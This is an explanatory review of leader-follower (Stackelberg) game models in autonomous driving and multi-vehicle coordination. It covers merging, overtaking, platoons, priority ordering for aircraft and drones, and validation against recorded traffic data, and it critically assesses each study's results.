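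### Merging into recorded traffic

Liu and colleagues tested the controller in three kinds of simulated traffic. In the first, three main-lane cars followed the leader and follower rules exactly. The controller identified the roles correctly in all four combinations they tried. It merged behind the three cars when all were leaders, ahead of them when all were followers, and between leaders and followers in the mixed cases.

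In the second kind of traffic, the main-lane cars used the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car ahead at a set distance. To simulate yielding, a car followed the merging car instead. The controller merged successfully in every reported case. In one case, no driver was yielding, but all three kept 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. The controller classified the second driver as probably a follower and merged ahead of that car. The merge worked because the gap was long, but the controller had misclassified cautious driving as an intention to yield.

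The third test used recorded traffic from NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle trajectories. Liu and colleagues found 198 merges in half an hour of morning traffic on US Highway 101. In each, the controller drove the merging car while every other vehicle repeated its recorded movements.

The controller completed 193 merges, a success rate of 97.5%. In four cases it ran out of lane before merging, and in one it collided with another car. According to Liu and colleagues, the failures happened mainly because the controller could not estimate the other drivers' intentions with enough confidence, or because the traffic left no safe gap.

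Replayed cars cannot react, which can make the controller look better or worse than it is. If a driver in 2005 slowed down to let the original car in, the gap opens in the replay whatever the controller does. But a replayed car also keeps going where its driver would have braked for the controller's car, so some of the failures might not have happened on a real road. In one success, the controller sped up to pass a truck, then dropped back and merged behind it, as the recorded driver had done. The truck driver had refused to yield in reaction to the recorded driver, and the replayed truck would have moved the same way whatever the controller did.

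The replay is a fair test of whether the controller can find gaps in dense traffic at realistic speeds, but it cannot test whether other drivers respond to a leader as the model predicts, because the replayed vehicles do not react to the controlled car. One collision in 198 merges would also be far too many on a public road.

### Leading compared with choosing at the same time

Another way to settle the roles is to make the automated car the leader in every encounter. Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, did this and compared the result with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither car leads. Their cost function has three parts:

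- Safety costs rise with the square of the closing speed, and they roughly quadruple when the gap halves.
- Comfort costs rise with the square of acceleration.
- Efficiency costs rise with the square of the shortfall from the speed limit or from the speed of the car ahead, whichever is lower.

Each driving style weights these parts differently. The aggressive style puts 80% of the weight on efficiency, the conservative style puts 70% on safety, and the normal style puts 50% on safety, 30% on comfort and 20% on efficiency.

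In one test, the automated car had to merge because its lane was ending, and in the other it came up behind a slow car on a curved three-lane highway. The table shows how much lower the automated car's costs were when it was the Stackelberg leader than in the Nash equilibrium.

| Driving style | Merging: safety, comfort, efficiency | Overtaking: safety, comfort, efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45%, 37%, 31% | 34%, 4%, 10% |
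| Normal | 22%, 20%, 22% | 31%, 26%, 27% |
| Conservative | 21%, 1%, 16% | 14%, 13%, 7% |

(For comfort in normal overtaking, the paper's text gives a reduction of 34%, but its cost values of 191 and 142 give 26%.)

The leading car usually waited a little longer than in the Nash version to get a better gap. With the aggressive style, it decided to merge after 2.72 seconds with a gap of 16.5 meters, compared with 2.24 seconds and 13.8 meters.

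Theory suggests that the leader should have lower costs. When the simulated follower replies as predicted, the leader gets this advantage almost by construction, though solving the game repeatedly weakens the guarantee. The figures leave out the follower's costs, so they do not show whether leading improved traffic or only moved some of the cost onto the follower. Each figure comes from one starting position, so it is hard to know how well the percentages would apply to other merges.

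Always making the automated car the leader works only if other cars do not use the same rule, since two cars that both lead can collide. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* instead lets the car that will reach the conflict point first lead. The cars may still disagree about which one that is. If one car is 2.00 seconds away and the other is 2.05, an error of a tenth of a second in estimating these times can make each conclude that it leads.

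All the cars in that study are automated. Each has an aggressiveness level κ between 0 and 1, and its cost is

$$(1-\kappa)\times\text{safety cost}+\kappa\times\text{efficiency cost}.$$

The safety cost for crossing paths grows rapidly as the gap between the two cars' predicted arrival times at the crossing point shrinks. To save computing time, a pair of cars plays the game only when their predicted collision risk exceeds a threshold. This cut the average calculation time for the Stackelberg version from 0.024 to 0.013 seconds per step. The software ran on a real-time control computer of the kind engineers use to test vehicle systems, but the traffic was simulated.

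Nash and Stackelberg planning produced similar driving. In the tests with five cars, Stackelberg planning raised the smallest margin between one pair of crossing cars from 2.53 to 3.93 seconds, while the other pairs gained at most 0.6 seconds. The followers drove much as they did under Nash planning, and the difference came mainly from the leader adjusting its speed.

Aggressiveness mattered more than the choice of equilibrium. When two cars had aggressiveness levels of 0.8 and 0.9, their smallest margin fell to 0.80 seconds even with an agreed leader. The safety of a Stackelberg equilibrium depends on its payoffs, since a leader whose payoff gives little weight to safety will accept a narrow miss.

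### Traffic with mixed levels of reasoning

All these comparisons put the Stackelberg planner among cars that more or less play its game. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, had already tested an earlier version among drivers who reason differently. Their traffic contained three kinds of driver:

- Level-0 drivers keep their lane and brake when they get too close to the car in front.
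- Level-1 drivers choose the best behavior on the assumption that everyone else is level-0.
- Level-2 drivers assume that everyone else is level-1.

Li and colleagues trained the level-1 and level-2 drivers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward.

The Stackelberg planner was a modified version of Yoo and Langari's. Its car was the leader, the two cars immediately behind were the followers, and it could also accelerate and brake. The other planner used a decision tree to compare the 49 plans possible with seven actions over two steps, assuming that all other cars would keep their lane and speed.

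In traffic with only level-0 drivers, no other car entered the safety zone, a 6-by-2-meter box around the controlled car, under either the decision-tree planner or the Stackelberg planner. Li and colleagues then mixed 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers and ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds at each traffic density. Both planners often violated the safety zone in this mixed traffic. With 20 cars on the road, the decision-tree planner violated it in 31.8% of runs, or 27.5% after tuning. The decision-tree planner was still safer than the Stackelberg planner and drove faster on average, but it needed more computing time.

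Many violations happened when two cars changed lanes at once. In one typical case, the planner moved left to pass a slower car just as that car moved left to pass a third. In another, the planner and a car two lanes over both moved into the lane between them. Neither planner predicted these moves, because the Stackelberg planner does not try to influence the cars ahead of it and the decision tree assumes that other cars do not react.

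A planner that ignored other drivers' reactions beat one that predicted them. But the comparison does not isolate the value of leading, because the decision tree looked further ahead and used the same reward function that Li and colleagues used to train the level-1 and level-2 drivers. The Stackelberg planner scored only the clear road ahead and the gap to the car behind. Its weaker results could come from those payoffs, its shorter view or wrong predictions. The experiment shows more clearly that a planner can look perfectly safe in traffic that matches its assumptions but fail often when drivers interact.

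### Persuading a driver to yield

The controller of Liu and colleagues assumes that a driver's role stays fixed during a merge, so it can only infer the role and adapt to it. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025), the role can change because the human driver also estimates whether the automated car is leading or following, and tends to take the opposite role. An automated car that approaches an intersection confidently can therefore cause a human driver who was leading to follow.

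The planner looks five seconds ahead in two stages. In the first, the human driver keeps their current role. In the second, the driver reconsiders based on what the automated car has done, and switches with probability p if the other role now seems more fitting. Two possible roles in each stage give four possible futures. The planner picks the trajectory with the best average payoff, subject to a chance constraint that keeps the predicted probability of coming too close at or below 2%.

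He and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crossing at about 4 meters per second, each roughly 20 meters away. They first gave both cars the ordinary leader and follower rules. The automated car went first in none of the 1,000 runs where the human driver started as a leader, and in 97.9% of the runs where the driver started as a follower. The table shows the results when they switched to the persuasive planner and varied its estimate of p.

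| Human driver starts as | True p | p assumed by the planner | Automated car goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

No collisions occurred in any run. Persuasion often worked even when the planner greatly overestimated p, but a slight underestimate could stop it entirely. He and colleagues attribute this sudden change to the 2% limit. If the planner estimates that 5% of leading drivers would refuse to switch, it must reject any plan that would be unsafe when they refuse. When the estimate was too low, the automated car even gave way to drivers who had been ready to yield from the start.

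The limit gives little protection against the opposite error, in which the planner assumes every driver will switch and does not account for the risk of a refusal. When the planner made this assumption and the true probability was 0.30, most drivers would not have switched at a given moment. The simulated cars stayed safe, probably because they were moving slowly and the planner could change course at every step. The same error at highway speed would leave less time to back out.

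A designer who wants the car to go first also has a reason to assume that drivers are easy to persuade. The tests by He and colleagues do not include two persuasive planners facing each other. If each planner assumed that the other would switch to following, both would approach as leaders, and safety would depend on one backing out in time.

The simulated human driver switches roles by the same type of rule that the planner uses to predict the driver. The results therefore show that the planner can exploit this driver model, but not that real drivers estimate roles or give way for the same reasons. He and colleagues name tests with people as a next step.

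### Leaving room for a wrong prediction

Overtaking raises the same problem at higher speed. Overtaking planners have commonly assumed that the slower car's speed is constant or known in advance. Game-based planners instead predict how that car will respond, but usually treat the prediction as exact. In *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also predict the response but allow for errors in the prediction.

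Their planner makes the overtaking car the leader, since it is the only car that the software controls. It divides the work between two controllers:

- The steering controller solves a Stackelberg game. It chooses the sideways movement while predicting how the driver of the slower car will speed up or slow down in reply. Yu and colleagues tuned this prediction to the most common reactions of drivers in a set of recordings from German highways.
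- The speed controller takes that prediction and adds a margin for drivers who react differently. The size of the margin depends on how widely the reactions in the recordings varied.

A chance constraint sets the margin. If errors in the predicted position followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 meters, keeping the chance of breaking the distance limit below 1% would require adding about 4.7 meters to the gap. The constraint uses one predicted reply with a spread of errors around it, while the one in the controller of Liu and colleagues weighs two exact predictions, one for each role.

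The safe gap also depends on which car would have to brake. Before the automated car pulls out, it must keep a safe distance behind the car ahead, and this distance grows with its own speed. Before it pulls back in, it must leave a gap that grows with the speed of the car it has just passed.

In simulations with polite and aggressive drivers, the planner made overtaking safer, quicker and more comfortable than several existing methods did. Yu and colleagues also conclude that it is fast enough to run in real time.

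The margin keeps the leader away from the smallest gap the other driver should accept, where a small error matters most. Its size still depends on which drivers were recorded, and drivers on German highways may react differently from drivers elsewhere. People may also treat an automated car differently from the human-driven cars in the data. The model assumes the slower car drives straight ahead, so the margin does not cover a driver who drifts toward the overtaking lane.

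## Coordinating teams of vehicles

A planner for merging or overtaking has to guess how an unfamiliar vehicle will respond. In a team, one company or controller can assign the leader and follower roles, have each vehicle transmit its plan, and program the others to respond to it, so most of the assumptions behind a Stackelberg game hold by design. But a company that controls every vehicle could also plan all the paths together, so the benefit of treating its vehicles as players is less clear.

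### Two kinds of leader

In a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together, the Stackelberg leader is the vehicle that commits first. It can be a different vehicle from the one at the front, which engineers also call the leader. Hu and colleagues tested their method for choosing the order of play on four one-tenth-scale trucks. At one point the method gave the rear truck the highest priority, so that truck planned first and the trucks ahead planned around it.

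A front vehicle may also not be a player in the game. In Jond (2023), *Control of Vehicle Platoons with Collision Avoidance Using Noncooperative Differential Games*, it holds a constant speed whatever happens behind it. A front vehicle is a Stackelberg leader when it chooses its own path or speed by taking into account how the others will respond, as the front car did in the earlier two-car spacing game.

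### Why the order matters

Suppose a truck and two cars reach a one-lane bridge at the same moment. The truck takes 6 seconds to cross and each car takes 2. If the truck goes first, the cars wait 6 and 8 seconds, for a total of 14. If it goes last, the second car waits 2 seconds and the truck waits 4, for a total of 6.

Three vehicles can be ordered in six ways, and ten in about 3.6 million. To find the order with the lowest total cost, Hu and colleagues need a way to predict the outcome of a given order and to avoid testing every order.

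### Planning one vehicle at a time

In sequential trajectory planning, vehicles plan one at a time in a given order. Each vehicle avoids the paths already announced and ignores the vehicles that plan later. One pass is enough, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of vehicles.

The first vehicle thus plans as if it were alone, although a Stackelberg leader is supposed to anticipate its followers. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the leader does no worse by planning this way. Both vehicles in a pair must have the same penalty for coming close, which each adds to its travel cost. The followers must also be cautious, meaning that they keep this penalty as low as they can even if the leader changes its path slightly.

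The leader has already chosen its best path and its followers have minimized the penalty, so it cannot reduce either its travel cost or the penalty. The result is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, in which no player gains from a small change of plan, though a very different path might still be better.

If a follower accepted a closer pass to save time, the leader might gain by moving over a little, and the proof would fail. The theorem also covers only vehicles that affect one another solely through the risk of collision, which excludes trucks that save fuel by driving in one another's slipstream.

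### Searching the orders

Branch and Play, the search algorithm of Hu and colleagues, builds each order one position at a time:

1. Fix the first vehicle, or the first few, and leave the rest unassigned.
2. Plan paths in which the unassigned vehicles avoid the assigned ones but ignore one another. Ignoring these conflicts makes the total cost look lower than it can really be, so it gives a lower bound.
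3. If the bound is higher than the cost of a complete order already found, discard every order that begins this way.
4. Otherwise, assign the next position and repeat.

On the bridge, if the truck goes first and the cars ignore each other, both cars wait 6 seconds, so the lower bound on the total wait is 12 seconds. If a car goes first and the other two vehicles ignore each other, each waits 2 seconds, so the bound is 4 seconds. The algorithm follows that branch and finds the order car, car, truck, which has a total wait of 6 seconds. It can then discard both orders that begin with the truck, since 6 is below their bound of 12.

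A second shortcut applies when two unassigned vehicles would not collide even if they ignored each other. Their relative order then makes no difference, so the algorithm tries only one of the two orders. This halved the average computing time in the air traffic simulations.

In the worst case, the algorithm still has to examine every order. It is guaranteed to find the best one only if no bound is too high, and sequential planning can break this condition because it finds only local optima. Hu and colleagues work around this by never assigning a longer order a lower cost than the partial order it came from, which can make the algorithm discard good orders. In an example with four aircraft, they checked numerically that the conditions held, and the algorithm found the best order after discarding half of the branches.

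### Aircraft, drones and miniature trucks

Hu and colleagues simulated teams of four, five and six aircraft on collision courses, with 100 random starting positions for each team size. The table gives the average total cost and, in parentheses, the share of runs in which the last aircraft took more than 55 seconds to arrive.

| Aircraft | Branch and Play | First come, first served | Random order | Approximate Nash |
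|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 (0%) | 1.24 (1%) | 1.19 (0%) | 3.61 (36%) |
| 5 | 1.41 (1%) | 1.73 (6%) | 1.70 (2%) | 5.40 (64%) |
| 6 | 2.00 (2%) | 2.43 (9%) | 2.55 (20%) | 8.73 (96%) |

Choosing the order cut costs by 16–19% compared with first come, first served, a common rule in air traffic control. With six aircraft, the last one arrived after 22 seconds on average instead of 32. First come, first served did no better than a random order for four or five aircraft. In one run with eight aircraft, it forced three low-priority aircraft to turn around and leave the control zone, and the last aircraft arrived after 34.5 seconds instead of 21.8.

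In a simulation, six drones had to form a half circle around a moving seventh. The seventh drone planned its own path and announced it, while Branch and Play chose the order among the other six. It tended to give priority to drones that were still far from their places. Over 20 trials, the drones took 67 seconds on average to get into formation, compared with 89 seconds when the order was random.

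The four miniature trucks computed their own paths on board and sent them to one another, while a desktop computer chose the priority order and broadcast it. At a roundabout, a truck already inside gave way to two that were about to enter, the reverse of the usual traffic rule, because otherwise both would have had to wait. In a merging test, the computer swapped the priorities of two trucks when it calculated that one could enter the highway before the other arrived. The tests show that the method can run on physical vehicles over a wireless link, but not how much time it saves, because Hu and colleagues ran no other method on the trucks.

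### Was the Nash comparison fair?

With six aircraft, the Nash method's cost was more than four times that of Branch and Play. Choosing the right order can explain only a small part of that gap, since a random order had a cost of just 2.55. The other three methods share one path planner, while the Nash method is a separate program that repeatedly approximates the game as linear-quadratic and is not guaranteed to converge. The comparison therefore reflects both the effect of leadership and the quality of the software.

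Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of a regulator to enforce an order. This is plausible, because two aircraft on a collision course may have two Nash equilibria, like the cars in the merging table. A fairer test would run the Nash method from several starting guesses and have every aircraft follow the equilibrium with the lowest objective value.

A Nash equilibrium can be better for the group than a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the two-car spacing game, the cars' combined cost was lower when they chose simultaneously than when the front car led one step at a time.

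### Platoons and formations

*A Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game with Multiple Followers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) models a formation in which the lead vehicle is also the first mover in the game. The leader tracks a desired path, and the followers try to stay at fixed distances from the leader. The followers respond to the leader but play a Nash game among themselves. Random disturbances affect the vehicles' motion, and no vehicle observes the exact state of the formation.

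All the followers receive the same noisy measurements, while the leader has less information than they do. This setup would suit a front vehicle that broadcasts its data but receives little back. Li and colleagues derive each vehicle's best control as a function of its estimate of the formation's state, using Riccati equations like those for the two cars. The leader can predict its followers' responses only on average, because they act on measurements it does not have.

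In Jond's platoon, each car behind the front one chooses its control to minimize its final spacing error plus its own control effort. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, with no first mover. In a simulation of five vehicles, the cars reached the planned spacing. But the derivation replaces each car's effort with the difference between its control and that of the car ahead. From the second follower on, the resulting cost differs from the one that defines the game. The substitution also turns each gap into a separate control problem, with no strategic interaction. The resulting formula may make a useful platoon controller, but it is weak evidence about how self-interested cars would behave.

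Neither study compares its game with a single joint optimization. The two-car spacing game allows that comparison, because a planner that controls both cars can minimize the sum of their costs.

| | Front car's cost | Rear car's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner minimizes the total | 20.7 | 20.7 | 41.4 |
| Both cars choose simultaneously | 22.9 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| Front car leads one step at a time | 18.2 | 38.0 | 56.3 |

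In the joint plan, each car closes 4.14 meters in the first step and 0.69 meters in the second. A company that owns both cars should use this plan, because its cost is 26% lower than when the front car leads. If the cars have different owners, the front car's owner would rather lead. The rear car's owner could change that by paying the front car's owner at least 2.5 to accept the joint plan, and would gladly do so because the plan saves the rear car 17.3.

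### Teams that learn an order

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at the same time. This can be unstable because each program has to adapt to others that are also changing. Some researchers therefore order the programs so that each one can learn to respond to those before it.

Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, trained two simulated cars with separate rewards. The first car across the finish line earned 10 and the other earned 5. The follower received the leader's action before choosing its own, and both cars had to keep their expected collision costs below a limit. In a merging test, the cars stopped colliding once training had settled, while an earlier leader-follower method without the limit still crashed in about 10% of runs. Both methods had a leader, so this comparison shows the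 benefit of the safety limit more than that of leading. At an intersection, the method earned nearly the same rewards as MACPO, a safety-constrained method without a leader, and its collision record was only slightly better.

In experiments with only two cars, Zheng and Gu found that the leader usually received a higher payoff than the follower. They outline two ways to add cars. One uses several leaders and several followers, with a Nash game among the leaders and another among the followers. The other arranges the cars in one long chain, like that of Hu and colleagues.

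With longer chains, the designer has to choose the order in which players decide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which both players earn 40 if one of them leads, but only 20 if the other does. They argue that changing the order normally shifts the equilibrium, because an equilibrium shared by both orders would have to satisfy the conditions for each, which means twice as many equations as unknowns.

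Counting equations shows what to expect in a typical game, but teams with a shared reward are an exception. If everyone has the same payoff, the leader can choose its part of the best joint plan and the others will complete it, whatever order they move in. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, several controllers with a shared reward each moved some of the joints of a simulated walking robot, yet some orders earned far more than others. These differences probably come from imperfect learning rather than different equilibria.

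Their method learns to switch the order as the robot moves, and on four tasks its average reward was 5–31% higher than the next-best method's. It avoids the hand-designed search rules of Branch and Play, which they criticize as hard to transfer to new problems. But it treats each order as a separate option, so they had to group the joints to keep the number of orders small.

In *TSC*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) have each simulated car estimate which neighbors it should yield to, instead of using a single order of priority for all the cars. The cars use only their own sensors and do not communicate. During training, the program learns these priorities from how the cars' paths later crossed. The table gives the percentage of time steps with at least one collision.

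| Scene (cars) | Earlier method without priorities | Earlier method with central priorities | TSC without its leader-follower part | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloverleaf interchange (20) | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Skewed intersection (8) | 6.40 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Merge (8) | 4.28 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Looped bypass (8) | 5.06 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 0.10 |

The cars' average speed was the highest of all the methods in three scenes and second-highest on the bypass, so they did not achieve this by driving slowly. The leader-follower part helped a great deal in three scenes but hardly at all at the skewed intersection, where the cars were still in collision for about 0.6 seconds of each one-minute run. That would be unacceptable on a real road.

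Leadership in TSC is mainly a training aid. The program predicts the leaders' actions to judge how promising a situation is, but the policy that drives the car does not take these predictions as input. No car announces or observes a commitment. All the cars share one policy, trained to maximize their average reward, so they have no conflicting interests.

*CoNav-UAV* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a search task in a simulated city between two drones. One flies high, looks for a target that matches a written description, and sends the coordinates of likely targets to the other, which flies low and tries to reach them without a collision. The high drone is the leader only in the game-theoretic sense, since the low drone acts on its instructions but doesn't follow its path. The high drone's reward falls if the low drone crashes, which discourages it from sending the low drone to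 dangerous places.

For targets 300 meters away, the best version came within 20 meters of 37% of them, compared with 6% for the best earlier method. These systems differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure the value of leadership. A narrower test ran the high drone on the same small language model as an earlier two-drone system. The success rate rose from 14.1% to 17.4% after the leader had learned alone, and to 20.8% after the two drones had adapted to each other. The last gain fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06).

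Training alternated between the leader drone and the follower drone. At one stage, performance fell after the leader changed its instructions and recovered only after the follower had trained on the new ones. A leader's best commitment depends on what its follower can do, which in this system depended on the commitments the follower had practiced with. Song and colleagues have not proved that the alternation converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

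### When one owner controls every vehicle

A joint planner can never do worse than the best order, because it could choose the paths that order produces, and it can do much better. Suppose two drones are about to pass 10 meters closer than is safe, and each drone's cost is the square of the distance it moves aside. Under sequential planning, the first drone does not move and the second moves 10 meters, so the total cost is 100 in either order. A joint planner moves each drone 5 meters, for a total of 50. The "socially optimal" order that Branch and Play finds is therefore optimal only among orders, and a joint plan may have a lower total cost.

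Sequential planning can also fail to find any workable plan. Suppose two robots have to swap ends of a narrow corridor that has one passing bay halfway along. If they travel equally fast, they reach the bay together, so the lower-priority robot cannot get out of the way in time. Planning fails whichever robot has priority, although a joint plan only needs one robot to pause briefly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that classical prioritized planning, an older robotics method in which each robot avoids those with higher priority, can miss a collision-free plan even when one exists.

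One argument for sequential planning is that joint planning takes too long. If the work grows with the cube of the number of vehicles planned together, planning eight aircraft jointly takes 512 times as much work as planning one, while a sequential pass takes 8 times as much. But Branch and Play needs a full or partial pass for each order it examines, so it loses its advantage over a single joint optimization if it examines more than about 64 of the 40,320 possible orders. When one owner controls all the vehicles, planning them sequentially in a reasonable order is a sensible shortcut that doesn't need game theory to justify it. The survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) lists Branch and Play alongside other ways to coordinate robots, including one that represents their paths in a single high-dimensional space, where collisions become obstacles.

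Another reply is that a joint planner needs too much communication. This is a good argument for TSC, whose cars exchange nothing, and for the two drones, which exchange only coordinates. It is weaker for Branch and Play, because a central computer needs every vehicle's position and each vehicle has to transmit its path. Poor communication may force teammates to act on different information, but it does not require them to have conflicting goals.

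The case for a game-theoretic model is strongest when vehicles have separate owners but share one regulator. Airlines, for example, have different preferences and information, and Hu and colleagues argue that this limits how much of their decision-making they will hand over. A controller may still have the authority to set the order of play, while each aircraft plans its own path. Choosing the order improves the outcome without requiring any aircraft to put the group's interests above its own. The drawback is that the first aircraft will not take even a small detour that would greatly help the others.

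Followers can also cooperate with one another. *Social Optima in Leader-Follower Mean Field Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) studies a leader that announces its control to a large number of followers, who then minimize their combined cost, each acting on limited information. This model would fit a road authority dealing with a single large fleet.

A regulator who chooses the order also has to know each vehicle's cost of delay, which Branch and Play takes as given. On the bridge, the truck goes last because everyone's time counts equally. If its owner persuaded the regulator that a second of the truck's time was worth more than three seconds of a car's, the truck would go first. The cars would then wait a combined 14 seconds, so their owners would also have a reason to exaggerate the value of their time.

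## Tests against recorded driving

Drivers on public roads are not told who leads and who follows, as vehicles in a team with a controller can be, so only observation can show whether they behave like leaders and followers at all. Researchers mostly study this with trajectory recordings, in which drones, fixed cameras or cars with sensors track the position of every nearby vehicle several times a second.

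Recordings have three uses:

- **Fitting payoffs** means choosing a model's weights so that its solutions match what drivers did. A good fit shows that the model can describe the behavior.
- **Predicting the next move**, on recordings that the fit did not use, shows whether the description also holds for other encounters.
- **Inferring who leads** means finding the roles that best explain the recorded movements. The answer depends on the payoffs the researcher assumes.

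None of these uses shows how drivers reason, because a recording contains their movements but not the alternatives they considered.

### Who changes speed first

A Stackelberg follower acts after seeing the leader act. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for this order in six collections of recorded driving. They estimated how fast each car would have driven if it had simply followed its route. They counted a speed change as beginning when the real speed differed from this estimate by more than 0.3 meters per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They found 11,879 encounters in which at least one car clearly adjusted its speed, 3,296 of them merges.

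| Recordings | Merges | Both cars change within 0.4 s | One car changes first | Order holds (share of previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION (mixed roads) | 225 | 59% | 37% | 87% |
| highD (German highways) | 63 | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD (German intersections) | 92 | 54% | 45% | 81% |
| rounD (German roundabouts) | 258 | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 81% |
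| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 92% |

In most of the remaining merges, only one car changed speed. One car therefore moved first and kept its place in the order, with at most one reversal, in 31–46% of merges, depending on the recordings. The typical encounter lasted only two to four seconds, which left little time for more than one reversal.

A driver who brakes second may not be responding to the first, since both may be braking for a third car. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the other car made a new speed change within two seconds of the first car's, and report a response in about 41% of the cases they could assess. This figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out cars that never reacted, and in the other 59% of cases the other car was already changing speed. The calculation also seems to count each pair in both directions. If so, an encounter with a clear action and response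 adds one response and one "already changing" case, and the figure could hardly exceed 50% even if every follower responded.

About 64% of the responses began within 0.4 seconds, which is less time than drivers usually need to react to another car's braking. Many were probably reactions to something both drivers saw, or moves the second driver had already decided on.

Li and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader-follower models suit different encounters, and that timing alone does not establish how drivers decide. Their method would miss a commitment a driver makes without changing speed, for example with a turn signal.

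### Fitting payoffs

In 1999, Kita published an early model of merging as a two-player game between a car on the ramp and a car on the main road, whose driver can give way. Yoo and Langari consider it a reasonable model of traffic but object that the other driver may care about things the game leaves out, and so may not do what its solution predicts.

Yoo and Langari compared their Stackelberg lane-change model with the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which a US road safety agency had ordinary people drive cars fitted with instruments. As the simulated drivers became more aggressive or inattentive, the proportions of crashes and near-crashes resembled those in the study. Yoo and Langari call this a qualitative comparison, not a true quantitative validation. The comparison also provides little evidence about leadership, since drivers who accept smaller gaps will have more near-crashes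 in almost any model.

According to Li and colleagues, most studies fix the structure of the game in advance and use driving data only to set its parameters. A wrong structure can go unnoticed because the fitted weights compensate for it. The safety margin in Yu and colleagues' overtaking planner is less vulnerable to this problem, because the spread of recorded reactions is useful even if the game's explanation of why drivers differ is wrong.

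More accurate payoff estimates can improve predictions whatever the game. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) estimates from three datasets how drivers combine safety and progress. Drivers might use a weighted sum, always giving up some time for a larger gap, or they might care only about progress once the gap is safe enough. Estimating this instead of assuming it significantly improved predictions under every solution concept tested. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) also infers payoffs from behavior, to predict when drivers will cut in.

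### Nash equilibrium against simpler rules

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, fitted 25 models to the same drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The data covered 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians and 43,765 decision points. They used the models to explain the maneuvers of drivers turning left or right and of the drivers whose paths they crossed, such as waiting for an oncoming car or proceeding.

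All the models allow for mistakes. If an action a is worth u(a) to a driver, the driver chooses it with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}}.$$

With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. The models differ in what drivers expect of others:

- Non-strategic drivers do not reason about others' choices. They pick the action with the best possible outcome or the one with the least bad worst case.
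- In a mixed population, some drivers are non-strategic and the rest respond to them.
- In the Nash models, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but sometimes miss it.

The Nash models fitted best overall. Sarkar and Czarnecki also fitted every model to a random three quarters of the data and tested its predictions on the rest, 30 times over. The Nash models again did better than the others, except for the one in which drivers consider only one typical path for each maneuver, which predicted worse than any other model. The best-fitting Nash models assumed that drivers also consider extreme paths, such as the fastest and slowest possible. The assumption about which paths drivers consider therefore mattered as much as the assumption about whether they play an equilibrium.

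The held-out test is the stronger evidence because the error measure used for fitting favors the Nash models. That measure compares each action with whichever equilibrium gives the smallest error. In the earlier merging table, merging and waiting each belong to an equilibrium, so the error would be zero whatever the merging driver did, even though the model would predict only a 50–50 chance of each.

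None of the 25 models is a Stackelberg game. Sarkar and Czarnecki treat the turns as simultaneous choices because neither driver knows what the other is about to do. They set the payoff weights by hand, at one half for respecting pedestrians' right of way and one quarter each for distance from other cars and for progress, and different weights might change the ranking.

### Cars and pedestrians without traffic rules

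In a shared space, a street with few or no signs, signals and markings, cars and pedestrians have to settle among themselves who goes first. *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (Johora, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulates such streets with a Stackelberg game. Each player can continue or slow down, and a pedestrian can also pass behind the car. Each player's payoff is −100 if both continue and −50 if both slow down. The other payoffs depend on speeds, angles and whether the car is already stopping.

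They tried three rules for choosing the leader: a random choice, the pedestrian, or the faster road user, which is the car. Choosing the faster road user worked best, but they give no scores for the comparison. With several cars, the first to notice the conflict leads. The leader does not necessarily go first. In the Hamburg recordings, for example, cars commonly stopped to let pedestrians cross.

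They compared the whole model with the social force model, a standard formula in which pedestrians move as if pushed away from one another and from obstacles. The table shows the average distance in meters between simulated and real positions for one of their best versions.

| Recordings | Scenes | Pedestrians, with game | Pedestrians, social forces only | Cars, with game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street in Hamburg | 103 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
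| Campus in Dalian, China | 30 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| Parking lot in Ohio | 26 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 2.46 |

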